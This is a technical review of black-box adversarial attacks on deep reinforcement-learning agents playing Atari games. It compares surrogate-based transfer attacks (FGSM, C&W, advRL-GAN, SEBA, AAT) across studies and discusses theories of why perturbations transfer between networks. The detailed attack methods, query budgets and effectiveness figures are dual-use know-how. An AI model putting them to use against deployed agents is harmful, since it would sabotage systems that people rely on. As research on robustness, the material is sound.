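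$$\eta = \varepsilon \sqrt{d}\, \frac{\nabla_x J}{\lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. Each pixel then changes in proportion to its influence on the loss. With 28,224 inputs, $\sqrt{d}$ is 168, so at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 the whole perturbation has a length of 0.168. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ makes the comparison fair, because it is the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$.

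In many cases an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ cut the return by half or more. The $\ell_1$ attacks did the most damage for a given $\varepsilon$. DQN policies were the most vulnerable of the three kinds, particularly to $\ell_\infty$ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Results for DQNs may therefore overstate how well an attack would work against other agents.

For the black-box attacks, Huang and colleagues computed the perturbation on one policy, the surrogate, and gave the altered frame to another, the victim. In transfer across policies, the two come from the same algorithm but different training runs. In transfer across algorithms, they come from different algorithms, so an A3C or TRPO policy might supply the perturbations for a DQN. They tried every pairing of the policies they had kept. When all three algorithms had three policies for a game, each algorithm's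 policies could be attacked through six ordered pairs in transfer across policies and 18 in transfer across algorithms. Where only one policy had qualified, as for A3C on Seaquest, there was no second policy for transfer across policies.

Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim. Perturbations computed from the victim's own gradients lowered the return most, followed by those from another policy trained with the same algorithm, and then those from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even so, transfer across algorithms significantly lowered the return in most games, especially at larger $\varepsilon$.

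Huang and colleagues plot the DQN victims separately, comparing their returns under white-box attack, transfer across policies and transfer across algorithms. However, the text does not quantify the gaps, and the ordering it gives covers all three kinds of victim together. The results also can't be converted into a DQN transfer rate to compare with Behzadan and Munir's 70%, because a transfer rate counts individual inputs and Huang and colleagues measured the effect on the score.

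With the $\ell_1$ limit, perturbations computed on a network trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as those computed from the victim's own gradients in most combinations of game and algorithm. In those cases, access to the victim's network gave the attacker little advantage.

But the $\ell_1$ attack is also the easiest to see, because it makes large changes to a few pixels, as with the false ball in Pong. Agents with quite different weights might well react to a false ball in the same way, since all of them have learned to follow the ball. If that is why the damage was nearly equal, the result shows more about what matters in the game than about a hidden flaw that networks share. This might not matter to an attacker, but it weakens the suggestion that transferred inputs are both reliable and imperceptible, because the much fainter $\ell_\infty$ attacks lost more of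 their effect in transfer. The induction test in Pong also used a method that makes large changes to a few pixels.

### What the second study adds

| | Behzadan and Munir | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | DQNs during training | DQN, TRPO and A3C policies after training |
| Games | one custom version of Pong | four Atari games |
| Surrogate learns from | the victim's experience | its own play |
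| Surrogate's architecture | similar to the victim's | the same as the victim's |
| Attack | FGSM and JSMA, towards a chosen action | FGSM, away from the preferred action |
| Measure | share of inputs that affect a second network; reward during training | return over ten episodes |

Huang and colleagues showed that adversarial inputs also transfer between independently trained agents. Their surrogates and victims had different starting weights and had trained on different episodes of play, and in the harder condition they had also learned by different methods. The attacks still transferred, though less effectively, so for these games the worry that reinforcement-learning agents might differ too much for surrogate attacks to work was largely unfounded.

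Measuring return also matters because a test on 100 stored states cannot show whether an agent recovers from its mistakes. In the Atari experiments, the victim kept playing from wherever the altered frames had led it, including situations it would rarely have reached by itself, and the surrogate had to supply useful perturbations there too. A lower final score means that enough of them worked at moments when the victim's actions affected the score.

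The attacker of a game-playing agent does not need every input to transfer, so a transfer rate of 70%, or even a much lower one, may be enough. Each frame gives the attacker another attempt, whereas an attacker of a classifier may get only one. If each of ten decisive frames had only a 30% chance of transferring, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. In practice they would not be independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and a surrogate that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next. The victim may also have time to recover from a single bad move.

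The attack took little computation even in 2017. Huang and colleagues trained each policy in two days or less on rented Amazon machines, using 200 million steps of play for each TRPO or A3C policy. Once the attacker has a surrogate, FGSM needs only one gradient per frame.

The study's main gap is that it did not vary the architecture. All three algorithms trained networks with the same layers: a convolutional layer with 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, another with 32 filters of 4 by 4, and a layer of 256 units before the output. Every agent also received a stack of four frames, reduced in the same way. Transfer "across algorithms" therefore means transfer between networks with the same layers but different training. Neither of the 2017 studies tested how much a wrong guess about the layers or the resolution would weaken an attack.

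The way policies were selected may also help the attacker. Huang and colleagues discarded the weaker policies, so every surrogate and every victim was a strong player. Excluding weak victims makes sense, since there is no need to attack an agent that already loses. But excluding weak surrogates means the results give little evidence about how the attack would work for an attacker whose own training run goes badly.

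Some support comes from outside video games. In their survey, Behzadan and Munir describe an experiment by Han and colleagues on agents that defend a computer network against malware by isolating infected machines or moving a critical server. The attacker could falsify the reports of which machines were infected, up to a limit at each step. It trained surrogates with settings that either matched the victim's or differed from them. In most cases the attack compromised the critical servers, and Han and colleagues found no significant difference between attacks that used surrogates and those with full access to the victim.

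### How the claim grew

The surrogate attack soon became the standard approach. In 2020, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* described most black-box attacks on such agents as relying on transfer, often from an agent the attacker had trained in the victim's environment. Wu and colleagues still take the strong view in their 2025 survey, treating transfer across algorithms as a sign that reinforcement-learning methods are pervasively vulnerable.

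Some recent descriptions claim more than the experiments tested. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits Behzadan and Munir with confirming transfer "across different network architectures". Their second network had a similar architecture, and they did not compare different architectures. The mistake is easy to make because the 2017 abstract describes transfer across "different DQN models", and two networks with the same layers but different weights are different models.

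*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise refers to "strong transferability" between distinct policy networks trained for the same task. Its example is an attack on an agent whose network has a memory of earlier inputs, which an attacker can quickly adapt for use against an agent whose network has none. This would be transfer between different architectures, but the attack has to be adapted first, so the example does not show that the same input works on both. The paper leaves the transfer of its own attack to future work.

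New attacks still build on the two founding results, transfer between DQNs and policy induction. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) cites both as precedents for its surrogate, which learns from recordings of safe behaviour without querying the victim.

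## The case that transfer cannot be relied on

Some researchers accept that adversarial inputs can transfer between agents but doubt that an attacker can rely on it. A surrogate's gradients show how to change the surrogate's decisions, but a victim that has learned different features may not react to the same change to its input. Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that an attacker should learn from the victim's own responses instead. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, kept the surrogate but changed how the attacker crafts inputs on it. They argue that transferred attacks weaken because the surrogate's gradients do not match the way the victim decides, and because the inputs overfit the surrogate, exploiting quirks the victim does not share.

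Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) described a difficulty specific to agents in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*. Their attacker watches the victim play and trains a model to predict its next action, or its next ten. A trained victim plays well, so the attacker rarely sees what it does after a mistake, and the attacker's model is least reliable once a perturbation has forced one. From their attacks on DQNs and other agents, they tentatively suggested that success depends on how well the attacker knows how the victim recovers. The lack of such observations also hampers targeted attacks, because an attacker who has never seen the victim take a certain action can hardly tell how to provoke it. Behzadan and Munir's attacker largely avoids this problem because it watches the victim from its first random moves.

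### Transferred attacks on A3C agents

Yu and Sun support their claim that transfer is not guaranteed with two studies of neural networks outside reinforcement learning and with their own experiments on agents. They trained victim agents with A3C on Atari games, crafted adversarial inputs on surrogates with different network architectures, and averaged each score over ten trials. They used both FGSM and C&W, a method named after Carlini and Wagner. C&W has no fixed $\varepsilon$ and searches by repeated optimization for a small change that makes the agent's preferred action unlikely.

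| Game and score without attack | Attack | Score, inputs from the victim's gradients | Score, inputs from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 20.62 | FGSM, ε = 0.001 | −20.70 | 20.58 |
| | FGSM, ε = 0.003 | −21.00 | 19.50 |
| | C&W | −19.50 | 20.53 |
| Breakout, 345.83 | FGSM, ε = 0.0003 | 55.30 | 142.40 |
| | FGSM, ε = 0.0005 | 18.90 | 116.60 |
| | C&W | 3.50 | 44.40 |
| Chopper Command, 3260 | FGSM, ε = 0.005 | 850 | 2390 |
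| | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 440 | 1980 |
| | C&W | 250 | 1890 |

The best evidence for the sceptical view comes from Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. FGSM with the victim's own gradients turned a near-perfect win into a near-total defeat. With a surrogate's gradients and the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, it lowered the victim's score by only 0.04 points. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small FGSM steps instead of one large one, did no better, leaving the victim with 20.90, slightly above its score without any attack.

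In Breakout, however, transfer worked fairly well. The faintest FGSM attack removed 59% of the score through a surrogate and 84% with direct access. C&W removed 87% through a surrogate. Chopper Command fell in between, with transferred attacks removing 27% to 42%.

These perturbations are extremely small. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.0003 is about a thirteenth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image. The headline figures for surrogate attacks on classifiers came from an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, which is a thousand times larger. It is surprising that such a small change transferred at all in Breakout. In Pong, tripling $\varepsilon$ lowered the transferred score from 20.58 to 19.50, so the surrogate's gradients may have been of some use there. Yu and Sun's Pong tests stop at 0.003, so they don't show whether 0.01 or 0.03 would have beaten the victim.

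Small differences between these scores are weak evidence, because the published comparison gives averages without any measure of spread. In Chopper Command, doubling the size of one transferred attack raised the victim's score from 2350 to 2930. One white-box entry for Pong is −22, which the game's rules do not allow. But the 41-point gap between direct and transferred FGSM in Pong is far too large for noise to explain.

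Yu and Sun's pictures of the perturbations may help explain why C&W transferred in Breakout but not in Pong. In Breakout it changed the bricks, the ball and the paddle, while in Pong it changed the whole screen. Changes to the ball may affect many agents alike, as the false ball in Pong may have done in 2017. Chopper Command fits this explanation less well, because C&W changed the whole screen there too and still reduced the score by 42%.

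### Learning from the victim's responses

Yu and Sun's alternative, advRL-GAN, makes the attacker itself a reinforcement-learning agent. The attacker's actions are perturbations, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. The other half of the name refers to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other: a generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. At each step of training:

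1. The attacker encodes the clean frame as a set of features and adds a learned perturbation to them.
2. The generator turns the altered features back into a frame.
3. The discriminator compares that frame with the clean one, which pushes the generator towards frames that look like the real game.
4. The victim acts on the altered frame, and the environment returns a reward and the next clean frame.

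After each episode, the attacker adjusts its perturbations towards those that reduced the victim's reward. Three other terms in the training loss steer the victim towards its least-preferred action, keep the altered features close to a normal distribution, and limit the total change in the pixels.

AdvRL-GAN reduced the Pong victim's score to −12.07, while every attack through a surrogate had left it at 19.50 or higher. In the other two games it barely beat C&W through a surrogate, with scores of 38.23 against 44.40 in Breakout and 1766.7 against 1890 in Chopper Command. But its perturbations were smaller, changing each pixel by about a third as much on average in Pong and half as much in Chopper Command.

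The method is black-box in that it does not use the victim's weights or architecture. But it needs the victim's least-preferred action in every clean frame, and an onlooker sees only the action the agent takes. To find the least-preferred action, the attacker would have to read the victim's action probabilities or, for a DQN, its Q-values. Training also takes 800,000 steps, each of which runs the victim on both the clean and the altered frame, for a total of about 1.6 million evaluations.

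Yu and Sun tested how much this information matters by retraining the attack with one part of the loss removed at a time. In Pong, dropping the term for the least-preferred action raised the victim's score by 32.6 points, to about 20.5, so the attack did almost nothing. Without the same term, the victim would still have scored only about 66 in Breakout and 1850 in Chopper Command. Pong was the one game where learning from the victim clearly beat transfer, and there the attack depended on information that an observer cannot get. Dropping either the limit on pixel changes or the term for the features also made the Pong attack fail.

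An attacker can also use the victim's answers without training a generator. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the victim's gradient by finite differences, nudging one input up and down and observing how the loss changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s + \delta e_i) - L(s - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

Here $e_i$ selects the $i$-th input and $\delta$ is the size of the nudge. The estimate removes the need for transfer, but it takes two queries per input, or 56,448 for a DQN's 28,224 inputs. At the 8 frames per second of Behzadan and Munir's Pong game, the attacker would need about 450,000 queries a second. Xiao and colleagues class the method as too slow for real time, even in a variant that first samples some pixels and then concentrates on the areas around the most influential ones. They avoid this problem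 by computing a perturbation from a few frames and reusing it on later ones. The estimate also requires the victim's Q-values or probabilities, because a tiny nudge almost never changes the chosen action.

They also describe a compromise, in which the attacker trains a surrogate to imitate the victim's Q-values and then crafts inputs on it with ordinary white-box methods. This addresses the complaint that a surrogate's gradients do not match the victim's decisions, but the attacker again has to see the Q-values.

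Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, a different group from the one that ran the 2017 Atari study, designed an attack that needs only the victim's chosen actions and the rewards. The attacker sends altered frames to the victim and trains a "shadow" Q-network to predict the return that follows. For a game with a fixed set of actions, its learning target is

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b \mid \tilde{s})\, Q_{\text{shadow}}(\tilde{s}, b)$$

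where $\tilde{s}$ is the altered next frame and $\pi(b \mid \tilde{s})$ is the probability that the victim takes action $b$ there. A DQN's target would contain the value of the best next action, whereas this one contains the value of whatever the victim does when it sees the altered frame. The shadow network therefore learns how well the victim will do under attack. Since the attacker owns the network, it can compute gradients and use them to train a generator, which learns to produce frames with a low predicted return. As in advRL-GAN, a discriminator keeps the frames realistic.

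The shadow network is still a surrogate, but unlike those of 2017, it models one particular victim under attack. To test how much the altered frames helped, Huang, Jin and colleagues trained the shadow network on clean frames instead, in experiments on simulated robots. A walking robot that scored 944 without an attack scored 118 under this weaker version of the attack and 36 under the full one. Learning from the victim's responses to altered frames evidently helped, but most of the drop in score occurred without it.

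SEBA also trains a world model, a network that predicts the next frame and reward, to reduce interaction with the real environment. The world model simulates four steps for each real one. The victim must still choose an action at each simulated step, so the attack on Atari agents used 80,000 environment steps but 400,000 queries to the victim. Once trained, the generator needs no further queries.

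The Atari victims used Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the DQN. With an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, SEBA lowered their average scores from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8858 to 982 in Alien. OPTIMAL, an earlier black-box method that learns from the victim, lowered them only to 32, 18 and 7400 despite using 2 million queries. Access to the victim's responses therefore does not guarantee a strong attack. Even SEBA left the Pong agent ahead of its opponent on average, although its $\varepsilon$ was about 31 times the one at which Yu and Sun's white-box FGSM had produced a near-total defeat. PA-AD, a white-box method, lowered the same agent's score to −21.

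Huang, Jin and colleagues did not compare SEBA with inputs transferred from an independently trained surrogate. Their results show that an attacker with 400,000 queries can do serious harm, but they do not show that the queries are more useful than a good surrogate.

### Crafting better inputs on the surrogate

He and colleagues tested transfer on DQNs directly. Their victims had the same layers as those in the 2017 Atari study. The black-box attacker could train in the environment but had no information about the victim, so it trained a surrogate with another algorithm and different layers. For Pong this was A2C, a version of A3C whose learners update in step. The appendix lists two related methods, ACER for Chopper Command and Seaquest and ACKTR for Qbert, but no surrogate for Breakout.

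| DQN victim | No attack | FGSM, direct | FGSM, transferred | AAT, direct | AAT, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 355.83 | 34.30 | 118.32 | 6.56 | 28.32 |
| Pong | 19.83 | −20.31 | 18.38 | −20.96 | −18.34 |
| Chopper Command | 3555.83 | 401.32 | 2015.46 | 408.68 | 568.56 |

The FGSM results resemble Yu and Sun's. Transferred inputs cut the DQN's score by two thirds in Breakout and by 43% in Chopper Command, but by only 1.45 points in Pong.

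The advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT), He and colleagues' own attack, did far more damage from the surrogate. Unlike FGSM, which treats each frame separately, AAT treats the attack as a sequence. Its transformer, the type of network used in large language models, takes in recent frames, the actions that followed and the perturbations so far, and outputs the next perturbation.

The attacker first records 40,000 episodes in which it attacks surrogates with FGSM, three other methods and random noise. From these recordings it estimates the advantage $A$ of each perturbation, which is how much more harm it did than is usual in that state. It then shrinks the estimate:

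$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91. This preserves small differences while preventing errors in the estimates from making any single perturbation look enormously effective. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match that advantage.

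He and colleagues credit the shrinking with keeping AAT from being misled by the surrogate, but their comparison suggests that it plays a minor part. Transferred AAT reduced the Breakout DQN's score to 28.32 with shrunken advantages and 35.32 with ordinary ones, compared with 118.32 for FGSM. Most of the improvement over FGSM must come from something else, perhaps from learning across thousands of episodes which perturbations did lasting harm.

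They also proposed their two reasons for weak transfer after the fact, and did not measure how well the gradients of surrogate and victim line up. If overfitting were the main problem, methods that optimize harder against the surrogate should transfer worse, but in Yu and Sun's results they mostly did not. In Breakout, the victim scored 80.10 under PGD through a surrogate and 44.40 under C&W, compared with 142.40 under a single FGSM step. In Chopper Command, PGD transferred slightly worse than FGSM, but C&W transferred best.

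AAT's success counts against the broad version of the sceptical view, because AAT relies on transfer. It learns only on a surrogate, yet it made a Pong DQN lose by about 18 points. EDGE, which attacks critical moments with C&W, also transferred in Pong, reducing the DQN's score to −9.22. He and colleagues also ran advRL-GAN through a surrogate, although Yu and Sun had designed it to avoid transfer. Against A3C victims in Pong, it produced a score of −11.36, close to its −11.18 with full access. Its effectiveness may therefore not have depended on learning from the victim.

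The EDGE result is hard to reconcile with Yu and Sun's. Both groups attacked A3C agents in Pong, using a form of C&W to craft perturbations on a surrogate with a different architecture. Yu and Sun's victim still scored 20.53, while He and colleagues' scored −6.54. The surrogates and perturbation sizes probably differed, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell which difference mattered.

Some of He and colleagues' other black-box figures are unreliable. For Qbert, the average scores under black-box attack are identical to those under white-box attack for every method and victim, as are most of the scores for Seaquest and Space Invaders. Another table in the same appendix gives different values. For example, the DQN's Qbert score under transferred AAT is 50.56 in one table and 598.55 in the other. The DQN's scores for Breakout, Pong and Chopper Command are the same in both tables.

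### How far the results conflict with those of 2017

In 2017, Huang and colleagues claimed that transfer across algorithms had a significant effect in most games, not all. A game in which transferred FGSM does almost nothing is compatible with that claim, so the newer results contradict the study less than they contradict the confident descriptions in later surveys.

Architecture alone may not explain the difference in results. All the 2017 agents had the same layers, and the later surrogates did not match their victims, but Yu and Sun changed the architecture for every game and transfer failed in only one. Neither later study tested a surrogate with the victim's layers under the same attack limit, so neither can show whether architecture was the cause. The papers also do not report how well the surrogates played. Huang and colleagues discarded their weaker agents, so a poor surrogate could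 explain part of the difference.

The studies also measured perturbation size differently. In the 2017 experiments, transfer across algorithms worked best under the $\ell_1$ limit. Yu and Sun's FGSM attacks make tiny changes to every pixel, and He and colleagues set an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit allows an average change of about 0.009 per input value, nine times the $\varepsilon$ at which Yu and Sun's transferred FGSM first failed in Pong. He and colleagues do not say what limit they gave FGSM. If it was the same, a larger perturbation was not enough to make FGSM transfer in Pong.

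The game seems to matter more than either group acknowledges. In both studies, transferred FGSM failed in Pong and partly succeeded in Breakout, even though the victims and surrogates were different. A missed ball in Pong gives the opponent one of the 21 points needed to win, while in Breakout it loses a whole life, so the same number of changed actions could lead to very different scores.

None of the later experiments repeats Behzadan and Munir's training-time attack. The failures in Pong all involve agents with fixed weights, so they do not contradict their policy induction result.

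Evidence for transfer between architectures also continues to appear. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) tests reinforcement-learning agents that detect network intrusions, including a DQN. The attacker computes a single perturbation on one model and adds it to every input of another. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.15, the perturbations made models of other architectures miss intrusions. Less is known about how this compares with a game, where the perturbation is usually far smaller and an agent can recover from a mistake.

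How much the conflict matters depends on what the attacker wants. Removing two thirds of a DQN's score in Breakout may be enough for an attacker who only wants it to play badly, but one who needs a Pong agent to lose cannot rely on FGSM and a surrogate. AAT made a Pong agent lose with no more access to the victim, so the failure in Pong probably has at least as much to do with FGSM as with transfer.

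## Why an input made for one network can fool another

The simplest case is a network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose three such networks receive the same four-pixel frame, and each gives UP a value 0.2 higher than DOWN. Each weight in the table is the change in this gap when the corresponding pixel's value rises by 1.

| Network | Gap weights | Change in the gap | New gap | Action |
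|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | (2, −1, 1, 0.5) | −0.45 | −0.25 | DOWN |
| Victim A | (1.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5) | −0.25 | −0.05 | DOWN |
| Victim B | (1, 1.5, −1, 0.5) | +0.10 | 0.30 | UP |

The attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. FGSM lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises the one with a negative weight, so the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). The third column shows the sum of these changes multiplied by each network's weights. Victim A switches to DOWN, while victim B prefers UP more strongly than before.

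B is no more robust than A in general. FGSM on B's own weights would move its gap by −0.40, compared with −0.35 for A. B withstands the surrogate's perturbation only because most of its weight has the opposite sign to the surrogate's.

Write $w$ for the surrogate's gap weights, $v$ for the victim's and $g$ for the victim's gap. A pixel on which the two networks' signs agree lowers the victim's gap by $\varepsilon|v_i|$, and a pixel on which they disagree raises it by the same amount. The victim therefore changes its action when

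$$\varepsilon\left(\sum_{\text{signs agree}} |v_i| \;-\; \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |v_i|\right) > g$$

For A the two sums are 3 and 0.5, which gives 0.25, enough to close the gap of 0.2. For B they are 1.5 and 2.5, so a larger $\varepsilon$ would widen the gap. In a real network, $v$ and $w$ are gradients that change from frame to frame, and the condition holds only approximately and for small perturbations.

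When networks have many inputs, an adversarial input can transfer between them even if their signs agree on only slightly more than half of the weight. Changing each of a DQN's 28,224 inputs by 0.001 can shift the gap by 2.8 if every sign agrees. Agreement on 55% of the weight would still shift it by 0.28, while a random pattern of signs would typically shift it by about 0.017 in either direction.

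This helps explain a surprising result in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016). The gradients of the image classifiers it studied were almost perpendicular to one another, yet untargeted inputs still transferred. If all weights have the same size, 55% agreement in sign corresponds to a cosine of only 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical in direction. Targeted attacks, which policy induction needs, are harder to transfer because the attacker's chosen action must overtake every other action, and each comparison has its own gap and gradient.

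In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis and colleagues (2018) found that, on handwritten digits, the better two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the perturbations crafted on them were. But they warn that alignment is only a relative measure, because the size of the victim's gradients also matters. Size matters in the condition above too, where doubling all of the victim's weights without changing its gap halves the $\varepsilon$ that the attacker needs.

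Cox and Bunzel's summary of that study in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists a third factor, the variability of the loss surface on which the attacker crafts its inputs. This factor is absent from the linear example, where the gradient is the same everywhere. On an uneven surface, the attacker can reach a sharp peak in the loss that exists only in the surrogate, a failure that *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) also describes. This is one form of the overfitting that He and colleagues blamed for weak transfer between agents.

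All this concerns when an input transfers. Researchers disagree more about why two separately trained networks should have gradients that agree at all.

### Similar decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a network's highest-scoring output changes. If two networks have nearly the same boundaries, an input that crosses one by a wide margin will probably cross the other.

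In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distances from images to models' decision boundaries, and between those boundaries, for three kinds of digit classifier (logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network). They moved in a straight line from each image towards the nearest image of another class, an adversarial input or a random point. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other along that line than the image was to either. For two neural networks, the average distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 from the image to the surrogate's boundary and 0.32 between the surrogate's boundary and the victim's. A perturbation of length 2 would therefore often be enough to fool both networks, and their attack used a length of 5.

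These distances would explain why JSMA transferred better when Papernot and colleagues made it continue past the surrogate's boundary.

Tramèr and colleagues also studied how many different directions would work. If an attack needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the increase in loss that the gradient direction gives, up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions are sufficient on their own. For $\alpha = 0.15$, the limit is 44. They found an average of 44 such directions for two simple networks, and 25 of these also fooled the victim. For convolutional networks, the type that a DQN uses, they found 15, of which about two transferred. However, random mixtures of the directions found on the convolutional surrogate still fooled the victim 63% of the time.

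*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) discusses the objection that similarity between models is mutual, while transfer often works better in one direction than the other. The difference can be large between reinforcement-learning agents. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), two agents learned to control a simulated hopping robot, one by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method related to TRPO, and the other by A2C. Adversarial inputs made for the PPO agent also worked on the A2C agent 98% of the time, but those made for the A2C agent worked on the PPO agent only 13% of the time.

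The objection is a stronger argument against any single score for how similar two networks are than against the idea that their boundaries lie close together. Transfer can be asymmetric even in the linear example. If victim A preferred UP by 0.3 instead of 0.2, the surrogate's perturbation would no longer change A's action, but A's own perturbation would still move the surrogate's gap by −0.35 and change the surrogate's action.

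More fundamentally, the boundary explanation nearly restates the fact that adversarial inputs transfer. An input changes the victim's action exactly when it crosses the victim's decision boundary, so the closeness of the two networks' boundaries explains transfer only if something else explains why they are close.

### Similar training data

Playing the same game may be enough for an adversarial input to transfer between two networks. Shared training data could explain the transfer between Behzadan and Munir's two DQNs, which learned from the same frames. But inputs also transferred between Huang and colleagues' agents, which were trained independently on different frames.

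In some tasks, an attacker can compute an effective perturbation from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then shifted each image along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This shift cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a simple neural network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

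The same researchers then built a case in which adversarial inputs did not transfer between two accurate models trained on the same data. They gave two pixels in the middle of each image positive or negative values, with opposite signs in images of 3s and matching signs in images of 7s. A linear model can't use this clue because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and tell the digits apart by the sign of the product. Before this change, more than 60% of adversarial inputs transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other.

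Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer a reason why the same data sometimes forces networks to have the same weakness and sometimes doesn't. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so it must store them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, where raising one feature partly raises or lowers others. An attacker can slightly change many apparently irrelevant inputs so that the interference adds up.

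The main test used an artificial task in which a small network had to represent several classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes. For each of three kinds of data, the test compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random starting weights. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotation, and 98% transferred. Rotation makes no difference because the best perturbation depends only on the angles between features.

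In all three cases, the surrogate and victim learned from the same kind of data, but how tightly that data constrained them varied between cases. A thousand attempts produced no adversarial inputs for networks with enough dimensions to keep all the classes apart.

The transfer rates come from this toy task. On real image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues showed that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar patterns of interference. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial inputs to exist, but not that it is necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds experiments on another image classifier and seriously considers whether superposition is the main cause. Neither study tests agents. Transfer might be more likely between networks trained on an Atari game, but this is a guess, based on the idea that a few objects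 moving in regular ways might leave a network little freedom in how it represents them.

### Shared fragile features

The best-known rival explanation is that the weakness comes from the task. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that predict the correct label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Because training rewards accuracy, networks learn to use these patterns, and separately trained networks learn many of the same ones. For a DQN, the equivalent would be a faint pattern on the screen that helps to predict reward. Researchers who tested attackers that only eavesdrop on the signals between an agent and its environment also favour this explanation.

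*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* starts from nearly the opposite hypothesis, that networks share the features people can recognize, while imperceptible features are specific to each network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) supports this hypothesis. Image classifiers trained on adversarial inputs made better surrogates than ordinary ones, and they relied more on an ostrich's head, body and legs than on the texture of its feathers. The false ball in Pong also fits this hypothesis better, since people can recognize a ball.

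In the superposition account, unlike the other two, a feature's fragility depends on how the network stores it. The same feature could be safe in a network that stores it separately but easy to disturb in one where it overlaps with others.

### Sensitive directions across states, games and algorithms

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested the shared-feature explanation on double DQN agents. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a task such as an Atari game. Double DQNs choose the best next action with one network and estimate its value with another to avoid overestimating it.

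1. Pick a random state from an episode of play and compute a perturbation that just changes the agent's action there.
2. Scale the perturbation to a fixed length, short enough that random noise of the same length barely affects the score.
3. Add this one perturbation to every frame of a different episode, either in the same game or in another one.

Korkmaz used two crafting methods, C&W and the elastic-net method (ENR), which is similar but favours changes to fewer pixels. The measure of damage is

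$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{score without attack} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{score without attack} - \text{worst score}}$$

where the worst score comes from taking the worst possible action in every state. An impact of 0 means no harm and 1 means that the agent did as badly as it could. Each figure is an average over ten episodes.

| Victim's game | ENR, same game | ENR, other game | C&W, same game | C&W, other game | Random noise |
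|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.649 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.019 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.956 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.228 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 1.000 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

Korkmaz compares transferred perturbations with noise, which Behzadan and Munir's transfer test did not do. With ENR, the perturbations did far more harm than noise, and one computed for a single frame of one game could ruin an agent's play in a game that looks quite different. With C&W, however, perturbations from another game did no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. In CrazyClimber, the impact was 0.993 with ENR and 0.036 with C&W. Korkmaz concludes that ENR finds sensitive directions more consistently. That may be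 right, but the general claim that games share these directions then rests heavily on one method.

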